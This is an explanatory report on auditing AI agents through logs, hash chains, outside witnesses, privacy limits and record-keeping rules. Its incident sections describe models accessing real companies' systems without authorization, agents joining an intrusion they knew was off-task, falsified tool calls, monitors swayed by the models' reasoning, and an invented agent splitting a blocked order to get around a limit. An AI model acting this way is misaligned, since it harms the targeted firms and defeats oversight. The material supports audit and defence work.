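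Kim and colleagues give two examples, both with Codex and GPT-5.5. In the first, the agent analysed air-quality data. Its first script failed because a software package was missing, and the graph linked the failed command to the repair, the successful second run and the final plot. In the second, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for working with networks. After the function passed its tests, the agent checked how similar functions handle missing nodes, then added a safeguard and a test for it. The final report mentioned one successful test run, but the graph showed which test covered which part of the code.

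The examples show that a reviewer can trace a claim this way, but the researchers did not measure whether reviewers find more errors or work faster with the graph than with an ordinary log. Only the Trace Records are a direct copy of what happened. A language model builds the two layers above them, so the groups and links can be incomplete or wrong.

LEDGER is also limited in handling ignored data because none of its six links means "contradicts". In the invented run, an auditor who followed the links back from the purchase of A would reach the evidence in its favour, but could miss the profit warning because the agent had not used it. An operator could add a link for contrary evidence, or list all delivered items that have no link to the decision. That list would include the warning, though most of its items would be irrelevant.

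### Evidence that models explained away

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to target. The environment and the instructions were therefore both at fault, regardless of how the models behaved.

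Anthropic had reported three of the incidents on July 30, after reviewing 141,006 runs. It said then that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. The September assessment withdrew that explanation because it was based on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

To test the explanation for Claude Mythos 5, the investigators showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly recognized such signs in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model treated 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and did not address whether the system was real for the other 27%. The evidence was therefore in the model's context, and the model could interpret it correctly in isolation.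 The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because only the copies had to answer whether the system was real.

An auditor could apply the same test to the purchase of A by giving the same model version only the profit warning and asking whether the warning is a reason not to buy. If the answer is yes, but the model's output during the run described the news as favourable, the model can interpret the warning correctly and the fault lies in how it processed the warning in context.

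The investigators also reran parts of the incident with changed evidence. At one decision point, Mythos 5 said the target might be real in about 11% of reruns, and in about 88% when the signs of a real system were stronger. It went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way, so a belief that everything was simulated cannot fully explain what it did. It abandoned its planned route only when a tool output included an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet.

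Claude Opus 4.7 had a different problem. Its reasoning said that its target was real, but it assumed that the exercise covered the target. The investigators tested both points by adding one item at a time:

| Item added to the record | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 interacted with the real system |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| Further evidence that the company was real | About 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | About 23% |
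| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none. Most of the remaining activity after the notice was reading pages or data.

In a third incident, an internal research model recognized a real company's name and stopped. When the investigators reran the model from that point for up to 10 actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns. An auditor who read only the original record would probably have overestimated how cautious the model was.

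Anthropic interprets these reruns cautiously, partly because another Claude model had to simulate the tool outputs in reruns of more than one step. Some of the misbehaviour may also have come from the model continuing harmful behaviour already in the record. The company could not find a single root cause in the training of Mythos 5. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

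### An intrusion with incomplete logs

In July 2026, AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, referred to a full log of more than 17,000 events. The company's later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover" between July 9 and 13. In Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, the developer of a logging tool says the company reported retrieving only some of the logs. The total number of actions is therefore unknown.

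Hugging Face could use those logs to reconstruct a timeline, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. At first, it could not tell which model was responsible. OpenAI's technical report later attributed much of the activity to one of its internal research models, which had been taking a cybersecurity test alongside GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face's timeline describes the attacker as "the agent", but the agents' transcripts showed that about 700 agents had taken part. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. At OpenAI, they had access to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

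The two investigations also disagree about the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the attacker wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, since many were already confident their tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents recognized the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. Hugging Face's action log could not have shown whether the agents were unaware of the limits or disregarded them. But the finding that they knew depends on their written reasoning, which proved unreliable in the case of Mythos 5.

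To test how complete their records were, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Most transcripts had small gaps, and some appeared to end early. At least 7% of transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, apparently only as small tests. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

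An operator can use the same completeness test for a trading agent. The auditor takes a random sample of trades from the broker's statement and looks for the model call behind each one. The test works only for events that leave a trace elsewhere, so it can't reveal missing records of declined trades.

### What automated reviewers miss

People cannot read records of this size unaided. Hugging Face used a language model to analyse its log in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. An operator should choose and test a model it can run itself before an incident.

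A quick automated search can miss whole sets of runs. Anthropic's July review overlooked a group of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. For the September assessment, the company searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This method relies on a sign that software can detect easily. An ignored profit warning has no such sign, although software could first select all purchases that followed a delivered warning about the same company.

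Reviewing models also make mistakes that are hard to notice. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in computing credits over six days, mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol agents that read the transcripts and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The reviewing agents often adopted the point of view of the agent under review, and one summary did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the reviewing agents were deceiving them deliberately, because the same model had taken part in the attack.

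Written reasoning can mislead a reviewer in the same way. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation had persuaded it. When the investigators removed the reasoning, leaving only the messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%. But with the internal research model, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm, and it flagged nothing when it saw the actions alone. An auditor should therefore do the review both with and without the reasoning, and examine runs flagged in either version.

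The auditor also needs to read some runs that the reviewer did not flag. If a random sample of 300 contains no ignored warnings, up to about 1% of the unflagged runs could still contain one, or 10,000 in a million. An easier check is to give the reviewer clean runs alongside copies with a planted fault, as Mohammadi did. This would expose a reviewer that flags everything, like the smaller model in that study, before anyone relies on its results.

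## Keeping the record complete, unaltered, private and affordable

Anyone investigating the purchase of A relies on records that the operator's own software wrote and that the operator could have changed afterwards. Protecting a log against later changes is easy, but showing that it was complete to begin with is much harder. Keeping everything an agent reads also creates privacy risks and storage costs.

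### A chain of three records

A hash, the short fingerprint of a text, changes completely if even one character of the text changes. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hᵢ is the hash of record i. In a typical version, described in halo-record's documentation, the software first puts each record into a standard form so that spacing and field order cannot affect the hash. The first record has 64 zeros in place of a previous hash.

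Three records from the invented trading run could form this chain, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters:

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | News search, items n1 to n8 delivered | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Declined: 100 shares of B | 3fa1 | 9c04 |
| 3 | Blocked: 400 shares of C | 9c04 | e27b |

If someone later removes n5, the profit warning, from record 1, its hash changes to 71d8. Record 2 still contains the old hash, 3fa1, so an auditor who recalculates the hashes finds the mismatch. Deleting record 2 also breaks the chain, because record 3 then contains a hash that matches no remaining record.

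Deleting the last record in a chained log leaves the chain intact, because no later record refers to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain revealed both at nine positions but missed both at the last event. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports the same gap for deletions at the end of its log.

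The operator can also delete record 2 and recalculate record 3 with 3fa1 as its previous hash. The shorter chain passes every check and contains no trace of the decision on B.

### Signatures and outside witnesses

A digital signature makes it harder for outsiders to rebuild a chain. The logging software calculates the signature from the record and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder who can edit the log but lacks the secret key cannot sign the altered records. The operator has the key and can sign altered records, so a signature does not protect an auditor from a dishonest operator.

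To detect a rebuilt chain, the auditor needs a witness, someone outside the operator's control who regularly stores a fingerprint of the log. halo-record, an open-source package by Brian Kuan, writes an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals to a hash-chained file, and the witness stores only the number of records and the latest hash. A witness that had stored "3 records, e27b" would expose the rebuilt chain, which has two records and a different final hash. The witness would not reveal the change if the operator had removed record 2 before the witness stored anything.

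The customer also has to trust the witness. Help Net Security points out that a witness the vendor runs itself proves nothing to customers. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service.

In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer to store fingerprints of the log on a public blockchain when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. The alternatives they list include timestamping services and transparency logs (public lists that only grow). They estimate that storing one fingerprint for every 100 events would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events on Ethereum, but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, this would leave up to the latest 100 seconds of the log unprotected at any time.

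Outside fingerprints also reveal a forked log, in which the operator keeps two versions and shows each to a different auditor. Each version passes its own checks. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the blockchain fingerprints detected all ten forks, while hash chains alone detected none.

### Integrity levels and overhead

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on four levels:

| Level | Protection | What it means for the record on B |
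|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change or delete it unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder it, but no hash ties it to the other entries |
| 2 | Hash-chained | A change breaks the chain unless someone recalculates every later hash |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can check the signature without relying on the original system |

The scale has no level for an outside witness, so an operator can reach level 3 and still rebuild its own log.

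The program that Nian and colleagues tested reached level 3 and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call. For 99% of 1,000 consecutive calls, the overhead was at most 23.1 milliseconds. These times include a network round trip and a policy check before each call, so hashing and signing account for only part of them. The full system in *Agent Flight Recorder* added a median of about 0.05 milliseconds per event and used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 in a plain log. The checks in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* take about 0.17 milliseconds per request, mostly to verify signatures. These delays are tiny compared with a model call, so they don't justify leaving a log unprotected.

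### Events that nobody wrote down

A log can be protected against tampering and still be incomplete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed and hash-chained log contains three emails with attachments and passes every check, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

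Zhao also proves that this limit is general. In one possible history of a month, every action followed the policy. In another, the agent also took one forbidden action and left it out of the log. The signed entries and the witness's fingerprints are identical in both, so no sound rule that uses only those can confirm that the agent complied. Confirming compliance requires an independent record in which any forbidden action would have appeared. Disproving compliance is easier, because one authenticated email is enough if a complete list of approvals contains none for that email.

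In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a real coding harness leave a model reply out of its log in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Logs can also lose events by accident. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This problem or one other left calls out of the logs of 19 of 28 unmodified runs. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the framework.

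The proposed solution is a *second writer*, a separate program that records the processes the harness starts, the files it changes, and what passes between it and the model. Software then checks this record and the harness's own against each other. In runs with GPT-5.5, this comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In separate runs, the best of three AI models that read the harness's record alone noticed about half of the alterations.

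A dishonest operator could rewrite the second record too, but the model provider may hold another copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the second record exactly. The method still needs testing on longer work, because no task in the study ran for more than seven minutes.

Completeness is hardest to check for reads and non-actions, because the broker has no entry for the news search or for the decision to decline B. A second writer would save the full request for model call m6, including the profit warning, and anything the model wrote about B. The operator would also need a recorder between the harness and the news service to capture the four news items that the harness held back. A trade that the model considered only in hidden reasoning would appear in neither record.

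*HANSARD* (2026) proposes numbering log entries separately for each channel, such as model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. If entry 41 follows entry 39, the auditor knows that entry 40 is missing. The method works only for channels that a recorder monitors.

### Recovering authorship when logs are missing

If the logs are gone, an auditor may have only the agents' final text. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains how the planted signals mentioned earlier reveal which agent wrote each part. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window across the text, scores each passage against every key, and marks a boundary where the best-matching key changes.

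The method attributed most tokens correctly but was much less useful for finding the cause of a failure. On transcripts from the Who&When collection with the agents' names removed, it helped a language model identify the agent at fault in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with at most 4.2% without it. With the names intact, the figures were 33% to 54%.

The operator has to install the method in advance and needs control over how the model picks each word, which customers of hosted models usually lack. Heavy rewriting of the text also gradually erases the signal.

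### The case against keeping everything

A search of news or company email can return personal details, trade secrets or inside information that the agent never needed. If the harness saves all the results, the log becomes a second copy of that sensitive material, often with different access rules from the original, and everyone who can read the log can see it.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits such copies. Under its principles of data minimisation and storage limitation, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and may keep that data only as long as the purpose requires. People can also ask for their data to be erased in certain circumstances. An operator therefore needs a reason to keep ignored material. "To establish whether the agent had a warning before it placed an order" is much more specific than "it might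 be useful", which is a weak reason, but it does not justify keeping for years every email that a search returned. Other laws may require firms to keep certain records for a fixed period.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, addressed agents' logs in guidance published in February 2026. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports that the authority accepts that logs help with audits but warns that excessive logging creates risks such as intrusive monitoring. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that requests for access or erasure can cover prompts and other intermediate material. An operator must therefore be able to find one person's data among everything its agents have read. According to Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, the AEPD recommends limiting logs, replacing names with codes and setting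 retention periods, among other measures.

Erasing personal data seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody can change. In *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, strongly discourages putting personal data on a chain as plain text. It describes alternatives, such as keeping the original elsewhere and putting only a keyed hash on the chain. Parts of the guidelines do not apply to a chain that a single organisation controls for itself, but the board says the same protective measures could be useful there.

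### What a hash can and cannot do

When the chain contains only hashes, the operator can delete the original text without breaking the chain. As with the Agent Audit Trail draft, an auditor can then use a hash to verify a preserved copy, but can't learn from the hash alone what the agent read. The same limitation applies to tool arguments in halo-record, which stores them as hashes and redacted summaries.

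An ordinary hash can reveal short or predictable data. For example, someone can find the phone number behind a hash by hashing every possible number and looking for a match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Hashed data may still count as personal data. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the final guidelines for not explaining when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous. An operator should not assume that replacing text with hashes takes a log outside the GDPR.

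### Four ways to protect the content

An operator that keeps the content can limit the harm in several ways:

| Method | What an auditor can still read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption with a separate key for each item | Any item whose key the operator releases | The operator can lose or withhold the keys |
| Redaction | The text without names, account numbers and similar details | It can miss sensitive material or remove evidence |
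| Access limits | Everything, if the auditor has permission | The operator still stores all the data |
| Short retention | Everything until the deletion date, then only hashes | Problems may come to light after that date |

Encryption suits audits best because it lets the operator release a few items without exposing the rest. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, an auditor who investigates 3 events out of 1,000 receives 3 keys. However, the system calculates the keys in each batch from one shared key, so anyone who obtains that batch key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch. Destroying one item's key does not erase the item, because the operator can recalculate the key from the batch key. An operator that expects erasure requests could instead give each item an independent random key.

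*aiAuthZ* (2026) combines encryption with a retention limit. Once the limit passes, the system clears the encrypted content, keeps each entry's hash and decision, and logs the deletion as a new event. The chain still passes verification, and an auditor can see that content once existed and when it was deleted. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that destroying keys may not satisfy the GDPR everywhere, partly because remaining details such as times and tool names may still identify a person.

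Redaction is riskier for ignored data. Software can recognise an account number by its pattern, but not a sentence about an unannounced merger. The operator also has to redact before anyone knows which details will matter.

### How much storage a fleet needs

Suppose an operator has 1,000 agents that each complete 20 runs a day, with 50 model calls per run. Each run starts with 40 KB of instructions and tool definitions, and each model call adds 8 KB to the history, including the delivered output. A tool call follows each model call, and the harness separately stores its 20 KB of raw output. Log entries for the 100 model and tool calls, at 512 bytes each, add about 0.05 MB per run.

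Saving the complete request at every call stores the early messages again and again. With n calls, a starting text of s and an addition of a per call, the requests take up

n × s + a × n(n − 1)/2

which is 50 × 40 + 8 × 1,225 = 11,800 KB, or 11.8 MB per run. Storing each message once takes only s + n × a, or 0.44 MB. The table assumes a storage price of $20 per terabyte per month and ignores compression and backups.

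| What the operator keeps | Per run | Per year | Cost of keeping a year's records for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request in full, plus raw outputs | 12.85 MB | 93.8 TB | $22,500 |
| Each message once, plus raw outputs | 1.49 MB | 10.9 TB | $2,600 |
| The same, if half of the raw output repeats text already stored for another run | 0.99 MB | 7.2 TB | $1,700 |
| Log entries with hashes only | 0.05 MB | 0.4 TB | $90 |

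Storing repeated text only once cuts total storage by almost 90%, and the saving grows with longer runs because the total size of the full requests grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. In the study by Dai and colleagues, the second record needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. It took up 2.78 times their size because two harnesses rewrote their whole log file at every step and the system kept each version.

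Sharing one copy of a text between runs makes erasure harder. If 300 runs refer to the same email, deleting it for one person removes it from all 300 records. Encrypting every run with its own key avoids that, but identical texts then encrypt differently, so the software has to store every copy. An operator can compromise by sharing public news between runs and storing private messages separately for each run.

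### Which failures sampling loses

An operator can save storage and reduce privacy risk by keeping full content for only some runs. A random 10% sample is good for estimating how often agents overlook warnings, but an investigator looking into a particular trade has a 90% chance of finding that its content was not kept. If a serious failure happens five times a year, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the sample includes none of them.

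Another option is to keep full content only for runs in which something risky happens, such as a large or blocked order. The harness must still hold every run's content temporarily, because recording that started with the order would miss the news the agent read before placing it.

Triggers that depend on actions also miss failures to act. If an agent already owns shares in A, reads the profit warning and does nothing, it sends no order to start the recording. The operator can catch more of these cases by keeping everything for 30 days and adding triggers based on later events, such as a sharp fall in the price of a holding.

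| Failure | Random 10% sample | Capture triggered by orders | Everything for 30 days, with later triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent buys A despite the warning | 90% lost | Kept | Kept |
| Agent owns A, reads the warning and does nothing | 90% lost | Lost | Kept if the price falls sharply within 30 days |
| Agent declines B because it misread the filing | 90% lost | Lost | Kept if research without an order is a trigger |
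| Customer complains after three months about advice based on an ignored warning | 90% lost | Lost | Lost unless another trigger applied earlier |

For the fleet above, 30 days of full content takes about 0.9 TB. If triggers select 5% of runs for longer storage and the operator adds a random 1%, those runs need about 0.65 TB a year. With hashes and basic entries for every run, the total after a year is about 1.9 TB, compared with 10.9 TB for keeping everything. The random 1% lets the operator estimate how many failures the triggers miss.

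### Proof that a warning was read

Operators may also worry that a detailed log will be used against them. A customer's lawyer could use it to show that the profit warning was in the model's input when it wrote the order, whereas without the log the firm could argue that its agent never received the warning. A lawyer could also search millions of stored items for a warning that looks obvious in hindsight, although most of what agents ignore is irrelevant.

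This worry is reasonable, but having no log may not protect the operator. The broker's records still show the purchase, a news archive shows that the warning was public, and the model provider may have a copy of the request. Without a log, the operator would lack evidence that could help its defence, such as proof that the news service never returned the warning or that the agent turned down similar trades for good reasons. Zhao recommends that auditors report a lost log as a separate record-keeping failure, even when they cannot tell whether the agent broke a rule. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant information.

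Kuan told Help Net Security that vendors also have a commercial reason to adopt records they cannot edit, because such records help close deals, and that insurers are starting to ask about them. His company's prospects depend on this demand, and he says most current users are engineers and security researchers trying the software out.

An operator can limit its legal exposure without discarding evidence. It should label a warning "delivered" rather than "read" or "known", because the log cannot show that the warning influenced the model. It should also set deletion dates in advance and suspend them when a dispute is likely, since deleting a record then can look like destroying evidence. If its own reviews find ignored warnings, it has to act on them, because a log showing that the operator knew about a fault and did not fix it is more damaging than one showing a single missed warning.

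## What laws and financial rules require

The law rarely requires a firm to record ignored warnings and rejected trades, though the firm may have good reasons of its own to do so. Financial rules in the European Union and the United States require detailed records of orders, and the EU's AI Act will require automatic logs from some AI systems. None of these rules expressly requires a firm to keep a document that an agent read and ignored, or to record a trade that the agent considered but never tried to place. Some of them probably do cover an order that the agent requested but a fixed rule blocked.

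### The AI Act's logging articles

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes logging duties only on systems it classes as high-risk. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* lists agents that score credit applications, filter job applications or price insurance among the examples. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's published text, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

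- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, monitor its operation

Article 12 prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches a database for a face. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the people who verified the result, and "the input data for which the search has led to a match". A provider can leave out a face that matched nobody. The one provision that mentions input data therefore excludes input that produced no result, such as evidence an agent read but did not use.

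*Article 13* requires the instructions for a high-risk system to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret its logs. Article 19, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change that period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. A bank that builds a credit-scoring agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

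Suppose this bank's agent reads a letter showing that an applicant has repaid a debt, ignores it, and gives the applicant a low score. An auditor could argue that the system should have logged the agent's receipt of the letter because it was relevant to identifying a risk. The bank could reply that Article 12 lists no such field and that its log of scores and times is enough for monitoring. The Act's definition of input data, as given in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), covers data "on the basis of which the system produces an output", and lawyers could disagree about whether that includes a letter with no effect on the score.

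The six-month minimum applies to everything the system logs automatically, so a bank that logs more must also keep more. Deleting full content after 30 days, as in the storage example above, could break the rule if that content counts as part of the logs. The rule covers only logs under the bank's control, so it probably excludes reasoning that a model provider keeps encrypted.

### New dates and unfinished standards

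These logging duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, and Help Net Security's guide, written in the spring, still gives that date. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation adopted on July 8, replaced it with two later ones:

| High-risk systems | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
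| Products, or their safety components, under the EU product laws in Annex I | August 2, 2028 |

The amendment entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change. Operators of agents often replace the model or rewrite the instructions, so they will need to know which of these changes count as significant.

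Two draft standards could fill in the details that Article 12 omits. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging and human oversight, and the international draft ISO/IEC DIS 24970 covers the logging of AI systems. Neither was complete when Help Net Security described them in the spring. If the EU listed the European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that followed it would be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A standard that listed delivered output as a log field would help an audit of ignored data more than Article 12 does now.

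### Trading agents and the AI Act

The invented trading agent would fall outside the logging articles even after 2027. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, does not currently consider AI in trading a high-risk use, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* and Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. The list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year, so this could change.

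According to an article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2026), the Act also leaves out investment advice and portfolio management. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, has no binding rules on the traceability of AI models either. The duty to keep records for a trading agent therefore comes from rules written for orders.

### When a trade becomes an order in the EU

The EU's general rule covers all orders and transactions in financial instruments, as ESMA's *Record-keeping obligations of HFT firms* (2017) explains. An order is covered even if it is never filled. If the invented agent's order for company C had reached the exchange and expired because no one was selling at $25, the firm would have had to record it.

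For most investment firms, Article 74 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565 requires a record of each initial client order and each initial decision to deal. A decision to deal comes before an order reaches the market, so this duty can start earlier than one based on submission. The model's request for 400 shares of C was arguably a decision to deal, although the position limit then stopped the order. There was no decision to deal in B, and the regulation has no matching duty to record a decision not to deal.

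High-frequency traders have a separate duty under the chapter *High-frequency algorithmic trading technique and final provisions*. They must record each order immediately after submitting it and keep the record for five years. This duty does not cover orders that the firm's own software blocks, because those are never submitted. An agent built on a language model is unlikely to count as a high-frequency trader, since a single model call usually takes seconds.

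The rules are much stricter about recording orders than about recording the information behind them. According to ESMA's 2017 answer, a firm must timestamp algorithmic orders to the millisecond, or to the microsecond for high-frequency trading. The invented records give times only to the second, which would be too coarse for the order for A. But the firm would not have to record when the news search took place, or even that it did.

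The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires firms engaged in algorithmic trading, including high-frequency trading, to block orders with unusual prices, values or sizes, and orders that threaten their own risk limits. A firm can override a block only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, with a check by its risk management function and authorisation from a designated person. In practice, a firm needs some record of the blocked order to follow this procedure, but the article on blocks does not list what to keep.

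That omission matters for the altered retry in the invented run, where the agent split its blocked order for C into two orders of 200 shares. RTS 6 also requires automated surveillance that covers every order the firm submits and can replay past orders. This surveillance would not necessarily cover the blocked order, so it could fail to detect that the agent had got around the limit without the authorisation an override requires.

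The duty also depends on whose software blocks the order. Some brokers let clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's trading code, an arrangement called direct electronic access. RTS 6 requires these brokers to record the orders their clients submit, including changes and cancellations, and any alerts from their own monitoring systems. If the broker had applied the position limit, it would have had to record the order for C. The exchange also keeps records for the authorities, but only of orders that reach it, in a format set by the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016).

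### United States order records

In the United States, Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers to record each brokerage order, and any other instruction to buy or sell securities, "whether executed or unexecuted". The record must include the terms, the account, the time the firm received the order, and any change or cancellation.

It is less clear whether the rule covers the blocked order for C. Under the rule, an "instruction" can be between a firm's partners and employees, so an order can be covered before it leaves the firm. If an employee had told a colleague to buy 400 shares of C for a customer, the firm would have had to record the instruction even if a risk limit then stopped it. An agent is not an employee, but it would be risky for a firm to assume that the same request from software needs no record. For trades on the firm's own account,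 the rule centres on completed purchases and sales, so it would not cover C.

The Consolidated Audit Trail is a central database of US stock and options orders, both those from customers and those that brokers originate themselves. The SEC rule that created it requires brokers to report each order they originate or receive, and each time they route, change, cancel or execute one. Here too, the answer for C depends on when a request inside the firm becomes an order.

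Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep order records for at least three years and to keep them easily accessible for the first two. A firm that stores these records electronically must either prevent changes to them or keep an audit trail from which it can recreate the originals. These requirements apply to records that firms must already keep and do not add an agent's inputs to them.

Rule 17a-4 also covers communications that relate to the firm's business, including internal ones, so it could indirectly preserve records of some rejected trades. If the agent had emailed an employee for permission to buy B and the employee had said no, the firm would probably have had to keep both messages. The rule might also cover a report in which the agent told a customer why it had avoided B. It is much less certain whether a news story that a tool returned to the model counts as a communication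 to the firm.

The table applies the rules to the invented run, assuming the operator is a regulated investment firm or broker-dealer. These duties generally don't apply to someone who runs an agent on a personal account, although they do apply to that person's broker.

| Rule | A: bought | B: declined by the model | C: blocked by the firm's own limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | No | No | No |
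| EU records of orders and decisions to deal | Yes | No | Probably |
| RTS 6, high-frequency order records | Only for a high-frequency firm | No | No |
| US Rule 17a-3 | Yes | No | Unclear for a customer's account, probably not for the firm's own |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Yes | No | Unclear |

No rule in the table requires the text of the profit warning, even for A.

### What regulators have said about agents

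ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), reproduced by RegAlert, brings many trading agents under the algorithmic trading rules. Using an algorithm to decide whether to initiate an order counts as algorithmic trading, even if a person must approve the order before it goes out, but using one only to inform a trader of an opportunity doesn't count unless the execution is algorithmic. The decision about B is therefore the kind that brings an agent under these rules, although no rule requires a record of that decision.

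The briefing could also help an auditor reconstruct the agent's configuration. Firms must timestamp, approve and record material changes to their algorithms. ESMA's examples include changing decision rules, adding data feeds and retraining machine learning components. A new version of the trading agent's instructions would probably count as a material change, and so might a change to the rule that delivers only eight news items. These records would show which rule was in force when the agent bought A, but not which four items the rule excluded.

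ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as non-binding. The briefing supplements binding duties in RTS 6, and national supervisors can use it to decide what to ask a firm.

US regulators have also relied on existing rules. As of the summer, the SEC and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees broker-dealers, had no record-retention requirements specific to AI, according to a panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers described in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The panel said existing duties on supervision, communications and record-keeping generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work.

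FINRA's 2026 oversight report made generative AI a separate area of focus. It warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. It suggests that firms log prompts and outputs and track which model version they used, but does not create a new duty to do so. How useful these logs are for auditing ignored data depends on what a firm counts as a prompt. A log of the full input at each model call would include the profit warning, but a log of users' requests would not. The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal 2026 included how firms supervise their use of AI, but these priorities do not create record-keeping duties either.

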